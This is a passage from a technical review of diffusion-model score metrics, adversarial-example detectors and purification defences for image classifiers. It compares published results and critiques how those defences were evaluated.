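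The IEM takes clean images as inputs and adds the noise inside the expectation, so it needs no separate lifting step and its distances don't depend on a single random draw.

Too little or too much noise makes the paths worse. When Saito and Matsubara computed a path between two portraits without noise, a second face appeared behind the first and merged with it. With the maximum noise, the transitions were no longer smooth, because little of the data's shape remained. The best-looking paths came from between 40% and 60% of the way through the full noising process. The numerical quality scores tended to be better at lower noise levels, even though the images looked distorted, so these scores are an imperfect guide to quality.

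### Tests on paths between images

The published experiments with the rank-one and Jacobian metrics mostly test interpolation, in which experimenters compute a path between two images and judge the images along it. None of the experiments measures an adversarial perturbation. On image data, the experimenters turn both endpoints into noisy images, find a path between them and denoise the points along it. Denoising improves the images on any path, so it is more useful to compare the metric's path with simpler paths that go through the same process.

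Azeglio and Di Bernardo compared the computed geodesics with exact ones on the sphere in 100 dimensions. The relative error was 4.92% at $\lambda=0$, where the metric is Euclidean, and 0.07% at $\lambda=1{,}000$. Larger values of $\lambda$ did not reduce the error further, so they used 1,000 in all their other experiments. Results were similar for a 50-dimensional sphere.

However, the weakness of the rank-one metric cannot show up on a sphere, because the straight line between two points leaves the surface only along the radius, which is also the direction of the score. The two-dimensional sphere has 97 other normal directions in this space, but the line does not move along any of them.

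The second test used Rotated MNIST, which contains each handwritten digit at 36 angles, ten degrees apart. A good path between two orientations of a digit should rotate the digit. On 100 test samples, the geodesics had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy) of 14.98, compared with 14.08 for straight lines. The geodesics' squared error was therefore about 19% lower. Their structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.650, compared with 0.578 for straight lines.

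Azeglio and Di Bernardo used Stable Diffusion and the 90 image pairs of MorphBench for photographs and artwork. LPIPS measures how much two images differ in the internal features of a trained image network. Lower is better for LPIPS and FID, and higher is better for PSNR.

| Path on MorphBench | LPIPS | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.361 | 148.2 | 21.28 |
| Circular arc | 0.396 | 171.5 | 20.36 |
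| NoiseDiffusion (adjusts the added noise) | 0.048 | 271.8 | 16.73 |
| Geodesic, rank-one metric | 0.358 | 140.6 | 20.88 |

The evidence that the rank-one metric improves paths between complex images is weak. Azeglio and Di Bernardo call the geodesic's LPIPS the best, although they print a far lower value for NoiseDiffusion. That value is probably a misprint, because NoiseDiffusion scored 0.458 and 0.489 on the two subsets that make up the collection. Even without it, the geodesic leads the straight line by only 0.003, with stated errors of 0.007 and 0.008. The FID difference is more substantial but only slightly larger than the combined errors, and the straight line did better on PSNR.

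Saito and Matsubara first tested the Jacobian metric on a C-shaped curve in the plane. Density should stay nearly constant along a path that runs parallel to the data. Its standard deviation was 0.070 along geodesics of the Jacobian metric, 0.107 along those of the inverse-density metric and 0.161 along straight lines. A curve in the plane has only one normal direction, so this test doesn't address their objection to the rank-one form either.

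On MorphBench, they report FIDs of 27.4 and 36.0 on the two subsets for the Jacobian metric, and 92.1 and 78.8 for their own implementation of the rank-one metric. These can't be compared directly with the FIDs in the table, because the two studies used different procedures. The comparison between the two metrics may also be unfair. The Jacobian paths used a *prompt adjustment*, which tunes the numerical form of the text description to fit the two images before the path is computed. The rank-one paths seem to have had no such adjustment, because they reproduced their endpoints with exactly the same error as straight lines and circular arcs.

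Their experiments on video allow a fairer comparison. The task was to predict the middle of three consecutive frames from the other two, so the correct answer was known. The table shows the results for DAVIS, a set of natural scenes, with squared errors in thousandths.

| Path on DAVIS | Squared error, no adjustment | Squared error, adjusted | LPIPS, no adjustment | LPIPS, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
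| Circular arc | 15.44 | 9.89 | 0.487 | 0.355 |
| Geodesic, inverse density | – | 13.25 | – | 0.334 |
| Geodesic, rank-one | 30.17 | 9.76 | 0.535 | 0.345 |
| Geodesic, score Jacobian | 13.52 | 8.78 | 0.500 | 0.318 |

The paper's main comparison is between the adjusted Jacobian metric, with an error of 8.78, and the unadjusted rank-one metric, with an error of 30.17. When both are adjusted, the rank-one error is 9.76, so most of the apparent advantage disappears. The Jacobian metric still has the lowest error on all three video collections, 8% to 19% below the rank-one metric. Without the adjustment, its LPIPS is worse than a circular arc's on all three, and on DAVIS its squared error is also higher than a straight line's, which is 12.14. The metric's benefit therefore depends on how well the diffusion model fits the images.

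Computing the paths is also slow. On one graphics processor, computing the path between two images took 178 seconds with the rank-one metric and 393 seconds with the Jacobian metric. Measuring a single perturbation with the matrix at one point takes much less computation because it doesn't require searching for a path.

Another experiment tested the Jacobian metric at individual points. Text-to-image models often use *guidance*, which exaggerates the text prompt's influence at each denoising step and can push an image away from the manifold. Saito and Matsubara reduced the part of this push that is long under their metric. At a common guidance strength, the FID over 30,000 generated images fell from 14.29 to 13.81, and the images matched their prompts as well as before. At a higher strength, it fell from 17.28 to 16.04. This is modest evidence that the metric identifies at least some harmful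 off-manifold directions.

The correction requires multiplying by $J^\top$ as well as $J$, and Saito and Matsubara approximate this by assuming that the learned Jacobian is symmetric. Refining the solution once more lowered the FID to 13.12, but a third round raised it to 23.03, an increase they attribute to accumulating approximation errors. Computing the length of a perturbation, $\|J\delta\|$, requires only $J$, so it does not need the symmetry assumption.

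## Do score-derived metrics separate adversarial perturbations from natural variation better than Euclidean norms?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. Studies of score-derived Riemannian metrics mostly evaluate paths between images. For example, Saito and Matsubara (2025) used an automatic image-quality measure to rate transitions between images in *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons with human judgements of similarity and from detectors that use the score to recognise attacked images. A Gaussian model, in which every length has an exact formula, helps to interpret both.

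### What a fair test would need

A fair test would measure adversarial perturbations, natural changes and random noise applied to the same photographs. The usual summary is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial perturbation is longer under the metric than a randomly chosen natural change. Separation is perfect if the AUC is 1, meaning every adversarial perturbation is longer than every natural change, or 0, meaning every one is shorter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

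The test has to compare the changes both at equal Euclidean length and at their usual sizes. At equal length, the Euclidean norm has an AUC of 0.5 by construction, so a metric with a higher AUC must be using something other than length. At usual sizes, the norm's AUC may well be close to 0, because attacks can be much shorter than natural changes. A full 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74, while a one-pixel shift of strong stripes has length 27.7. Flagging short changes instead wouldn't be a useful rule, because a camera that moves by a hundredth of a pixel also produces a short change. To work as a filter, a metric needs a high AUC at usual sizes, because a single threshold has to pass the natural changes and stop the attacks.

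The lengths could be matched by multiplying the striped image's pixel differences by 0.063, which would reduce their length from 27.7 to 1.74. But the result would be the original image with a faint copy of the shifted one over it, which is not a natural image. A better method would be to reduce the cause of the change, using Robey's model of natural variation, $G(x,\delta)$, which changes an image $x$ by varying a nuisance parameter $\delta$, such as the lighting. An experimenter could reduce $\delta$ until the change in the image has the required length. This definition covers different views of one scene but not the difference between two separate photographs of cats, so the experimenter must state which kind of natural variation the test uses.

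Random noise of the same size as an attack serves as a control, because it also moves an image off the manifold but rarely changes the classifier's label. If a metric assigns attacks and noise the same length, it measures departure from the manifold rather than what makes an attack harmful.

### A Gaussian example

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, the data have standard deviation 1 in each of 30 tangent directions and 0.01 in each of 3,042 normal directions. For this model, with an unlimited signal-to-noise ratio $\Gamma$, the Information-Estimation Metric (IEM) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the change in each direction in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction.

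An attack of Euclidean length 0.5 in a normal direction has Mahalanobis length $0.5/0.01=50$. A natural change can be made by replacing one sample's 30 tangent coordinates with another's. Each coordinate then changes by an amount with variance 2, so the typical length of the change is $\sqrt{60}\approx7.7$ under both measures. The natural change is therefore about fifteen times as long as the attack under the Euclidean norm, but less than a sixth as long under Mahalanobis distance.

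| Change | Euclidean | Mahalanobis | IEM, $\Gamma=100$ | IEM, $\Gamma=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in a normal direction | 0.50 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Random noise | 0.50 | 49.8 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| New tangent coordinates | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| New normal coordinates | 0.78 | 78.0 | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| Complete new sample | 7.8 | 78.4 | 10.9 | 3.5 |

As the last row shows, the result depends heavily on how natural variation is defined. Two complete samples are typically 78 apart in Mahalanobis distance, which is further than the attack moves an image. These distances vary little from pair to pair, so the AUC is almost exactly 1 if a natural change affects only the tangent coordinates and almost exactly 0 if it is the difference between two complete samples. If that difference is scaled down to the attack's Euclidean length of 0.5, its Mahalanobis length is 5.0, a tenth of the attack's,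 and the AUC rises to 1.

Most of the distance between two samples comes from the thickness of the data. Each of the 3,042 normal coordinates adds about 2 to the squared distance, for 6,084 of the total 6,144. If the normal coordinates stand for film grain or sensor noise, two photographs of exactly the same scene are about 78 apart. An attack of length 0.5 is much shorter, but it concentrates its length in one direction instead of spreading it over thousands.

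The metric also barely distinguishes the attack from random noise, to which it assigns a value of 49.8. Even this small gap depends on the attack being exactly normal to the data. If 1% of the attack's squared length were in tangent directions, its value would be 49.75.

This problem would remain even if the data lay exactly on a manifold. Bamberger and colleagues describe a 2025 result that $I+\sigma^2J$, where $J$ is the score Jacobian, converges to the projection onto the tangent directions as the noise level $\sigma$ falls. The product $\sigma^2\|J\delta\|$ therefore converges to the Euclidean length of the normal part of a perturbation $\delta$. This usefully excludes tangent movement, but it weights all normal directions equally, whether or not the classifier is fragile in them.

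The table also shows that the IEM ranks the attack and the tangent change in the same order as the Euclidean norm at both $\Gamma=1/4$ and $\Gamma=100$. The order reverses only when $\Gamma$ exceeds about 245, which corresponds to noise of standard deviation 0.064. The score Jacobian metric, with the same noise added to both images, reverses the order at any noise level below about 0.26. A published result for one value of $\Gamma$ or the noise level may therefore be weak evidence about another value.

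### Agreement with human judgements

Ohayon and colleagues tested the IEM on TID2013, LIVE and CSIQ, three databases of photographs and distorted copies, where people had rated how similar each copy looked to its original. The IEM used a denoiser trained on ImageNet photographs, without human ratings. With $\Gamma=1/4$, its rankings of the copies agreed with the human rankings about as well as those of the best measures trained on such ratings.

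This is good evidence that the metric captures visible similarity, but not that it assigns large distances to adversarial perturbations. People see almost no difference between a photograph and its adversarial version but easily notice a change of pose, so a metric that agreed perfectly with people would assign a smaller distance to the perturbation than to the change of pose, as the Euclidean norm often does.

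The value of $\Gamma$ is another reason for the same caution. At $\Gamma=1/4$, the weakest noise has standard deviation 2. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as in another of Ohayon and colleagues' experiments, that equals the full range from black to white. Noise this strong hides the fine structure that separates tangent from normal directions in the Gaussian example.

A fourth database, TQD, comes closer to the fair test because it compares a narrow kind of natural variation with artificial changes. It pairs images of textures, such as leaves and brick walls, with other samples of the same texture and with blurred or compressed copies of themselves. People are expected to find two samples of one texture more similar than a clean image and its distorted copy, even when the two samples are much further apart in Euclidean distance.

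The ordinary IEM did poorly on TQD. A modified version with $\Gamma=10^6$ beat every other measure except DISTS, which its designers built to handle textures. The modified version multiplies the squared difference between the two scores, at each noise level, by $4z_\gamma^2$, where

$$z_\gamma=\log\frac{p_\gamma(\gamma x_1+w)}{p_\gamma(\gamma x_2+w)}$$

compares the probabilities of the two noisy images. It therefore gives more weight to changes that make an image more or less probable.

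The Gaussian example suggests why this might help. The log-densities of two complete samples typically differ by about 55, while the normal attack lowers the log-density by about 1,250. A measure that uses the change in log-density can therefore rate the attack as larger than the difference between two samples, which Mahalanobis distance does not. But random noise of the same length lowers the log-density by about 1,240, so the attack is still hard to distinguish from noise by this measure.

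The modified version also has drawbacks. It may violate the triangle inequality, so it is generally not a proper distance, and it did badly on the three photograph databases. Ohayon and colleagues then trained a network to choose the weighting, which worked well on all four databases. But that network learned from human ratings, so its success is weaker evidence of what the score alone can do.

### Changing an image at a fixed Euclidean distance

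In another experiment, Ohayon and colleagues made part of the equal-length comparison. They added random noise to a photograph, then adjusted the noise by gradient steps to make the IEM as small or as large as possible. After every step they rescaled the noise to keep the PSNR fixed, which also fixes the noise's Euclidean length.

They used five PSNR levels between 30 and 10 decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a PSNR of $P$ decibels means a root-mean-square change of $10^{-P/20}$ per value. At 30 decibels this is 0.0316, almost exactly the 8/255 used in a standard attack. At 10 decibels it is ten times as large.

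Minimising the IEM gave images that looked natural and kept the structure of the original, even at 10 decibels, while maximising it gave unstructured noise. For changes of the same Euclidean length, the IEM therefore depends strongly on direction, and the directions in which it is small resemble natural changes. This is the strongest evidence that a score-derived metric captures differences that the Euclidean norm does not.

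Noise had the largest IEM of the changes measured, which is less encouraging. If that value is close to the maximum for its Euclidean length, an attack of the same length can't have a much larger IEM, though it could have a smaller one. Ohayon and colleagues did not measure any attacks on classifiers, but it would be simple to compute the IEM of a 30-decibel attack and compare it with the values for noise and a small camera movement.

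The experiment is also limited for this purpose because its main evidence is the appearance of a few photographs, without a separation score. In addition, the optimisation worked through the noise levels one at a time, from coarse to fine, instead of following the gradient of the complete IEM, so the resulting images may not be the exact extremes of the metric.

### Detectors built on the score

The many AUC values reported for detectors don't measure how well a metric separates adversarial perturbations from natural variation. A detector classifies a single image as natural or not, whereas a metric measures the change from one image to another.

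In the Gaussian example, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is $3{,}072\pm78$ for a natural sample and $5{,}572\pm127$ after an attack of length 0.5. A detector using this distance could therefore separate the two almost perfectly, even though the attacked image is closer to its original than another natural sample would be. For an attack of length 0.1, the detector's AUC would be only about 0.81.

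The simplest score-based detector uses the length of the score at one noise level. The score tends to be longer at improbable images, so attacked images should have longer scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that attacked images usually did have longer scores on ImageNet, but that the lengths for attacked and unattacked images overlapped heavily. The detector's accuracy also varied greatly with the noise level.

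They proposed averaging the score over many noise levels instead:

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps of the noising process. This *expected perturbation score* (EPS) is a vector with as many entries as the image has pixel values. The detector uses a trained similarity function to compare this vector with the EPS vectors of a set of natural images, and flags the image if its EPS differs too much from theirs. The comparison uses the direction of the vector as well as its length.

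The detector separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was at least 0.999 against seven attacks of size 4/255. On ImageNet, its AUC was 1.000 against all seven, while the length of a single score gave AUCs from 0.68 to 0.98. The length of the EPS vector alone gave AUCs from 0.72 to 0.999.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that an attack shifts the EPS, but the theorem assumes that natural images follow a Gaussian with equal variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction. At step $t$, a perturbation $\varepsilon$ then shifts the average score by an amount of size

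$$\frac{\|\varepsilon\|}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2+\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the factor by which the process shrinks the image and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. The size of the shift depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation but not on its direction. So the theorem doesn't explain why an attack should stand out from noise, or from a natural change, of the same length. Any such explanation has to come from the uneven shape of the data, which the theorem leaves out.

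Long, Lin and Yang (2024) later added the missing noise control in *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*. They counted both clean images and images with random noise as normal, using noise of the same intensity as the attacks. They tested EPS on CIFAR-10 along with several detectors that use the classifier's internal features or outputs. The table shows AUC values. The last two columns come from their test on a VGG-19 classifier, with a budget of 8/255 for L-infinity attacks.

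| Attack | EPS, clean images only (Zhang and colleagues) | EPS, clean and noisy images | Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's features, clean and noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AutoAttack | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Square | – | 0.51 | 0.86 |

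On a second classifier, a ResNet-50, the AUC for EPS ranged from 0.50 to 0.96. The average over both classifiers and all six attacks was 0.72. If half the normal images were noisy, and EPS separated attacks perfectly from clean images but not at all from noisy ones, the AUC would be $(1+0.5)/2=0.75$, which is close to that average. This can't be the whole explanation, because the individual values vary too much. Long and colleagues don't report separate results for clean and noisy images.

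The lower values probably don't come from the larger attack budget, because larger perturbations should be easier to tell from clean images. But the comparison isn't a clean replication, because Long and colleagues were testing a rival to their own detector, used different classifiers, and trained a logistic regression on the features each detector produced.

Their own detector had an AUC between 0.95 and 1.00 in the same test. It repeatedly removes the pixels that contribute most to the classifier's prediction, fills them in with another network, and measures how much the image and the classifier's outputs change. Against most of the attacks, output changes were more informative than pixel changes. This fits the Gaussian example, in which the data alone do not determine which normal directions are harmful. Information about the classifier can separate an attack from noise, but a metric that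 uses it no longer measures only distance from the data.

The more recent *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses features instead of scores. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the nearest class of clean images, estimating each class's covariance in a way that limits the influence of contaminated data. The method is close to the Gaussian calculation above, but it measures distance in a trained network's feature space instead of pixel space.

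Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar attacks. When Long and colleagues trained the EPS detector's final regression on one-step gradient attacks and tested it on DeepFool, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that detectors designed for gradient-based attacks perform poorly on attacks produced by generative models. The diffusion-based detector of Lorenz and colleagues had a similar weakness.

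The ordinary test images vary in pose and lighting, but none of these experiments isolated that variation to test whether the metrics distinguish it from adversarial perturbations. A photograph taken from an unusual angle might also have an unusual score, and a useful detector would have to accept it.

### LPIPS as a comparison

A score-derived metric also has to compete with distances that come from other trained networks. In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed replacing the usual cap on pixel changes with a cap on LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a trained network. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of suitably normalised features, the attacker may choose any image $\tilde x$ with

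$$\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

For a small perturbation $\delta$, this distance is approximately $\|J_\phi\delta\|$, where $J_\phi$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features. LPIPS therefore has a local metric $J_\phi^\top J_\phi$, which has the same form as the score Jacobian metric, but its directions come from an image classifier rather than a denoiser.

This could make LPIPS better at separating attacks from noise. A perturbation that fools one classifier often changes the features of another, while noise of the same length may change them less. But a large LPIPS distance would not show that an image had left the data manifold, for the same reason that a classifier's Fisher metric cannot.

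LPIPS is also insensitive to some image changes, which an attacker can exploit. When Ohayon and colleagues minimised LPIPS at a fixed PSNR, the images had unnatural artefacts. They report such artefacts for the measures other than the IEM even at 25 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 14/255 per value. A cap on LPIPS may therefore admit some visibly damaged images. The IEM did better in this comparison, but a fair test would need to include both metrics and real attacks on a classifier.

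### Noise levels and errors in the score

In the Gaussian example, the metrics separate tangent from normal directions best at low noise, but a trained denoiser is likely to be less reliable there. At $\sigma=0.01$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has length about 0.55, so the network was trained on noisy images about that far from a clean one. A full 8/255 attack has length 1.74 and puts the noisy image about 1.8 from the clean image, over three times the usual distance. At $\sigma=0.1$, the attack raises the distance only from about 5.5 to 5.8. The metric then depends less on how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but the Gaussian example suggests that it also separates tangent from normal directions less well.

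EPS averages scores over noise levels, which made its detector much less sensitive to the choice of level than one using a single score. The IEM also combines many levels, but the user still has to choose the finest one. Ohayon and colleagues suggest basing it on the fine structure of the data or, for a learned density, on the complexity and size of the training set, but say that choosing it systematically is an open problem. Choosing the value that gives the highest AUC on the test images would overstate the metric's performance, so a fair test would choose it on separate images.

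*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the score to set how much noise each image receives before a diffusion model cleans it. When the length of a single score set the noise, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 89.7% to 92.8% for one cleaning method. Its accuracy under an adaptive attack was 47.2%, compared with 48.0% without the score, a difference within the stated errors. For a second method, accuracy under the same attack fell from 36.7% to 34.2%. The paper concludes that the length of a single score depends too strongly on the noise level to distinguish natural from adversarial images completely. These figures are only indirect evidence about separation because they measure the classifier's accuracy after cleaning.

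### Computing cost

The IEM requires far more network calls than the score Jacobian, which requires two. Ohayon and colleagues divided the range of noise levels into 512 steps and denoised both images at each step, for a total of 1,024 calls per pair. They found that 128 steps, or 256 calls, gave the same results. They consider the amount of computation perhaps the method's most important limitation. The metric of Bamberger and colleagues requires only one call.

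The basic test should be computationally feasible for small images. Applying three kinds of change at two sizes to 1,000 photographs gives 6,000 pairs to measure. At 256 calls per pair, that is about 1.5 million calls. Testing against an attacker who adapts to the metric takes much more computation, because the attacker has to differentiate through the calls and repeat the calculation at every step.

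### Attackers who minimise the metric

Most attacks in these experiments minimise Euclidean length or stay within a pixel budget, without trying to keep a score-derived length small. Zhang and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack, but it adapts its steps to the classifier, not to the detector. High AUC values against such attacks may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows the metric.

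A linear classifier on the Gaussian data shows what such an attacker could gain. Suppose its weights have norm 1 in the tangent directions and 2.76 in the normal directions, and its output for some image is 1. The shortest perturbation in Euclidean terms that brings the output to 0 has length 0.34 and Mahalanobis length 32. An attacker who minimises Mahalanobis length instead multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and moves along

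$$\delta=-\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

This perturbation also brings the output to 0, but its Mahalanobis length is only 1.0. Its Euclidean length has risen to 1.0 too, and almost all of it is in the tangent directions. If the metric is exact, the attacker has therefore kept the Mahalanobis length small only by moving along the manifold, which produces either an on-manifold adversarial example or an image whose true class has changed.

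An attacker can also exploit a learned metric by looking for normal directions that the network wrongly treats as tangent. The experiment at fixed PSNR is mildly reassuring, because minimising the learned IEM produced natural-looking images and exposed no obvious errors of this kind. But the optimisation did not target images that a classifier gets wrong. A stronger test would minimise the IEM while maximising the classifier's loss, then have people check the labels of the resulting images.

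There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any metric makes detection easy. Florian Tramèr proved that a detector robust to all attacks within some distance $\varepsilon$ would yield a classifier robust to attacks within $\varepsilon/2$. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns the existing classifier's label for that image. The clean original is one such image, if the detector accepts it. Any other accepted image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original by the triangle inequality, so a robust detector would accept it only if the existing classifier labels it correctly. The search may be far too slow to use, but the argument works for any proper distance, including Mahalanobis distance and the IEM.

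## Can the manifold be used to make classifiers robust?

A defender can use the data manifold to clean each input before classifying it, reject suspicious inputs, or produce training images. The robustness of these defences should be judged by adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence in full and designs the perturbation around it. Many of them did well in their first tests but badly under adaptive attack.

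### Cleaning images with early generative models

*Purification* passes an input through a generative model and classifies the result. *On the Need For Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) gives the reasoning. If a classifier separates the classes perfectly on the manifold, every misclassified point lies off it, and moving the point to the nearest place on the manifold should correct the label. For photographs, nobody has such a classifier or the accurate model of the manifold that this method also requires.

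Song and colleagues built a purifier called PixelDefend from the PixelCNN they had used to measure the probability of attacked images. It goes through an image value by value and replaces each one with the most probable brightness level within 16 steps of the original. The PixelCNN computes these probabilities from the values already cleaned. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend raised a network's lowest accuracy against attacks of 8/255 from 0% to 46%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Adding a simple form of adversarial training raised the lowest accuracy to about 70%.

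*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator that turns a short code into an image. It searches for the code whose image is closest to the input, as Stutz and colleagues did to measure distances from the manifold. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes, and the classifier is given the closest image found instead of the input. On MNIST, four classifiers kept between 92% and 99% accuracy against attackers who knew the network's parameters.

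### Why those results were misleading

Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which hides the gradient that an attack would follow. But the rounding doesn't remove the adversarial examples, because a small change to a pixel can still change the purifier's output. For example, raising a value from 0.24 to 0.26 changes the rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3.

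PixelDefend's choice of the most probable level is a step of this kind. When Song and colleagues attacked the classifier and purifier together, the gradients vanished and the attack returned images identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the unusable gradient with an approximation, and their attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%.

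In Defense-GAN's own results for one-step attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST, all four classifiers were more accurate when the attacker knew everything than when the attacker had to work from a substitute network. The first classifier, for example, kept 98.8% accuracy against the fully informed attacker but only 91% to 93% against the one using a substitute. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the informed attack must have been failing for technical reasons.

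Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial images inside the generator's range. A perfect projection onto that range would leave such an image unchanged and so offer no protection against it. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and moves these images a little, which is probably why the group's practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

### A connected generator and separate classes

A generator's range also differs from the data manifold for a mathematical reason. A generator is a continuous function, so it maps a connected set of codes to a connected set of images. The codes usually come from a Gaussian, which covers one connected region. If cats and trucks lie on separate pieces of the manifold, a generator that produces both must also produce images between the two pieces.

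Suppose the data consist of two points in the plane, (−1, 0) for one class and (1, 0) for the other, and the generator is $G(z)=(\tanh(100z),\,0)$. Only about 1.2% of random codes give a first coordinate between −0.9 and 0.9, so nearly all samples from the generator lie close to a data point. But Defense-GAN searches over all codes, however improbable. If an attack moves (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.2), the nearest data point is still (1, 0), but the nearest point in the generator's range is (0.7, 0). The search removes the vertical part of the perturbation and keeps the horizontal, which leaves the point on the segment between the two data points, where the classifier has seen no training data.

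Jang and colleagues prove a version that allows for noise in the data. They consider the region where the noisy density exceeds a threshold. If the gap between classes is more than twice a radius determined by the noise, there is a threshold for which the region contains the whole manifold and no connected piece of it contains two classes. A continuous generator cannot approximate such a distribution properly, however long it trains, if its codes come from a distribution with a different number of pieces. Drawing the codes from several separate regions would avoid the mismatch.

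The theorem shows that the bridges exist but not that they pass close to real images, so it does not predict how far an attacker can lower a classifier's accuracy. It also does not apply where classes touch, as with handwritten digits that people find ambiguous.

### Purifying with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It first adds noise to the attacked image, just as Azeglio and Di Bernardo do when they lift a clean one. It then runs a diffusion model's reverse process, which removes the noise in many small steps and adds a little fresh noise at each. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. For CIFAR-10, the noising stops a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual schedule, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, for pixel values from −1 to 1. That is roughly five times the largest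 change in an 8/255 attack, so the noise is much larger than the perturbation but leaves the object recognisable.

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about purification, but neither shows that it brings an attacked image closer to its original. The first shows that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean images. Noise does this to any two distributions, including those of cat and dog images, so too much of it also destroys the label. The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original, but the bound is never smaller than the perturbation. For CIFAR-10, a term in the bound other than the perturbation exceeds 26, while a full 8/255 attack has length 3.5 on the same scale.

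In the first results, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, higher than the adversarially trained networks in their comparison. To attack the whole system, they needed gradients through dozens of network calls. Computing these directly takes too much memory, so they solved a second equation numerically to get them. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that this method gives poor gradients. They instead differentiated directly through an approximation of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. They also averaged each gradient over 20 random draws of the noise, because a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next.

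| Defence | Test | Accuracy in earlier evaluation | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, small L2 changes | 92–99% | 55% |
| ADP (score-based purifier) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| GDMP (diffusion purifier) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% |

The last three figures in the right-hand column are Lee and Kim's. A separate re-evaluation in *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.8%, which makes a figure in the mid-forties fairly credible. Accuracy also falls quickly as the attack budget grows. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier whose classifier was 70.7% accurate on clean images. An earlier attack at 4/255 had reduced this to 42.2%, and the paper's new attack at 8/255 reduced it to about 19.9%.

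The results also depended on the attack algorithm. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, even when the attack used the better gradients. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purification scores higher than adversarial training under AutoAttack but lower under projected gradient descent with averaged gradients. A fair comparison uses each defence's lowest accuracy across attacks.

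DiffPure did hold up against smaller perturbations. When Lee and Kim capped the L2 norm at 0.5, less than a third of the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, their best attack left accuracy at 79.5%, about what Nie and colleagues had claimed.

### How much of the protection is randomness?

Nie and colleagues also tried a deterministic reverse process, which lowered accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.9%. They saw the randomness as part of the defence. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) tested how much protection remains without it by fixing the random numbers in advance and letting the attacker use the same ones.

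| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| New random numbers each time, ordinary gradient attack | 71.9% |
| New random numbers each time, averaged gradients | 59.3% |
| Same random numbers for attacker and defender | 23.7% |

On ImageNet, at 4/255, fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. Liu and Wei explain that an averaged gradient is optimised for the purifier's average behaviour, while the test uses one particular draw of the random numbers. The averaged attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on that draw.

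The 23.7% measures what the purifier itself contributes. It isn't the accuracy to expect against a real attacker, who usually cannot know the defender's random numbers. However, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one favourable draw, so protection that depends on randomness is weaker than the 59.3% implies. That figure also depends on the attacker's effort, since Lee and Kim's averaged attack on DiffPure was considerably stronger.

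### Purified images end up further from the originals

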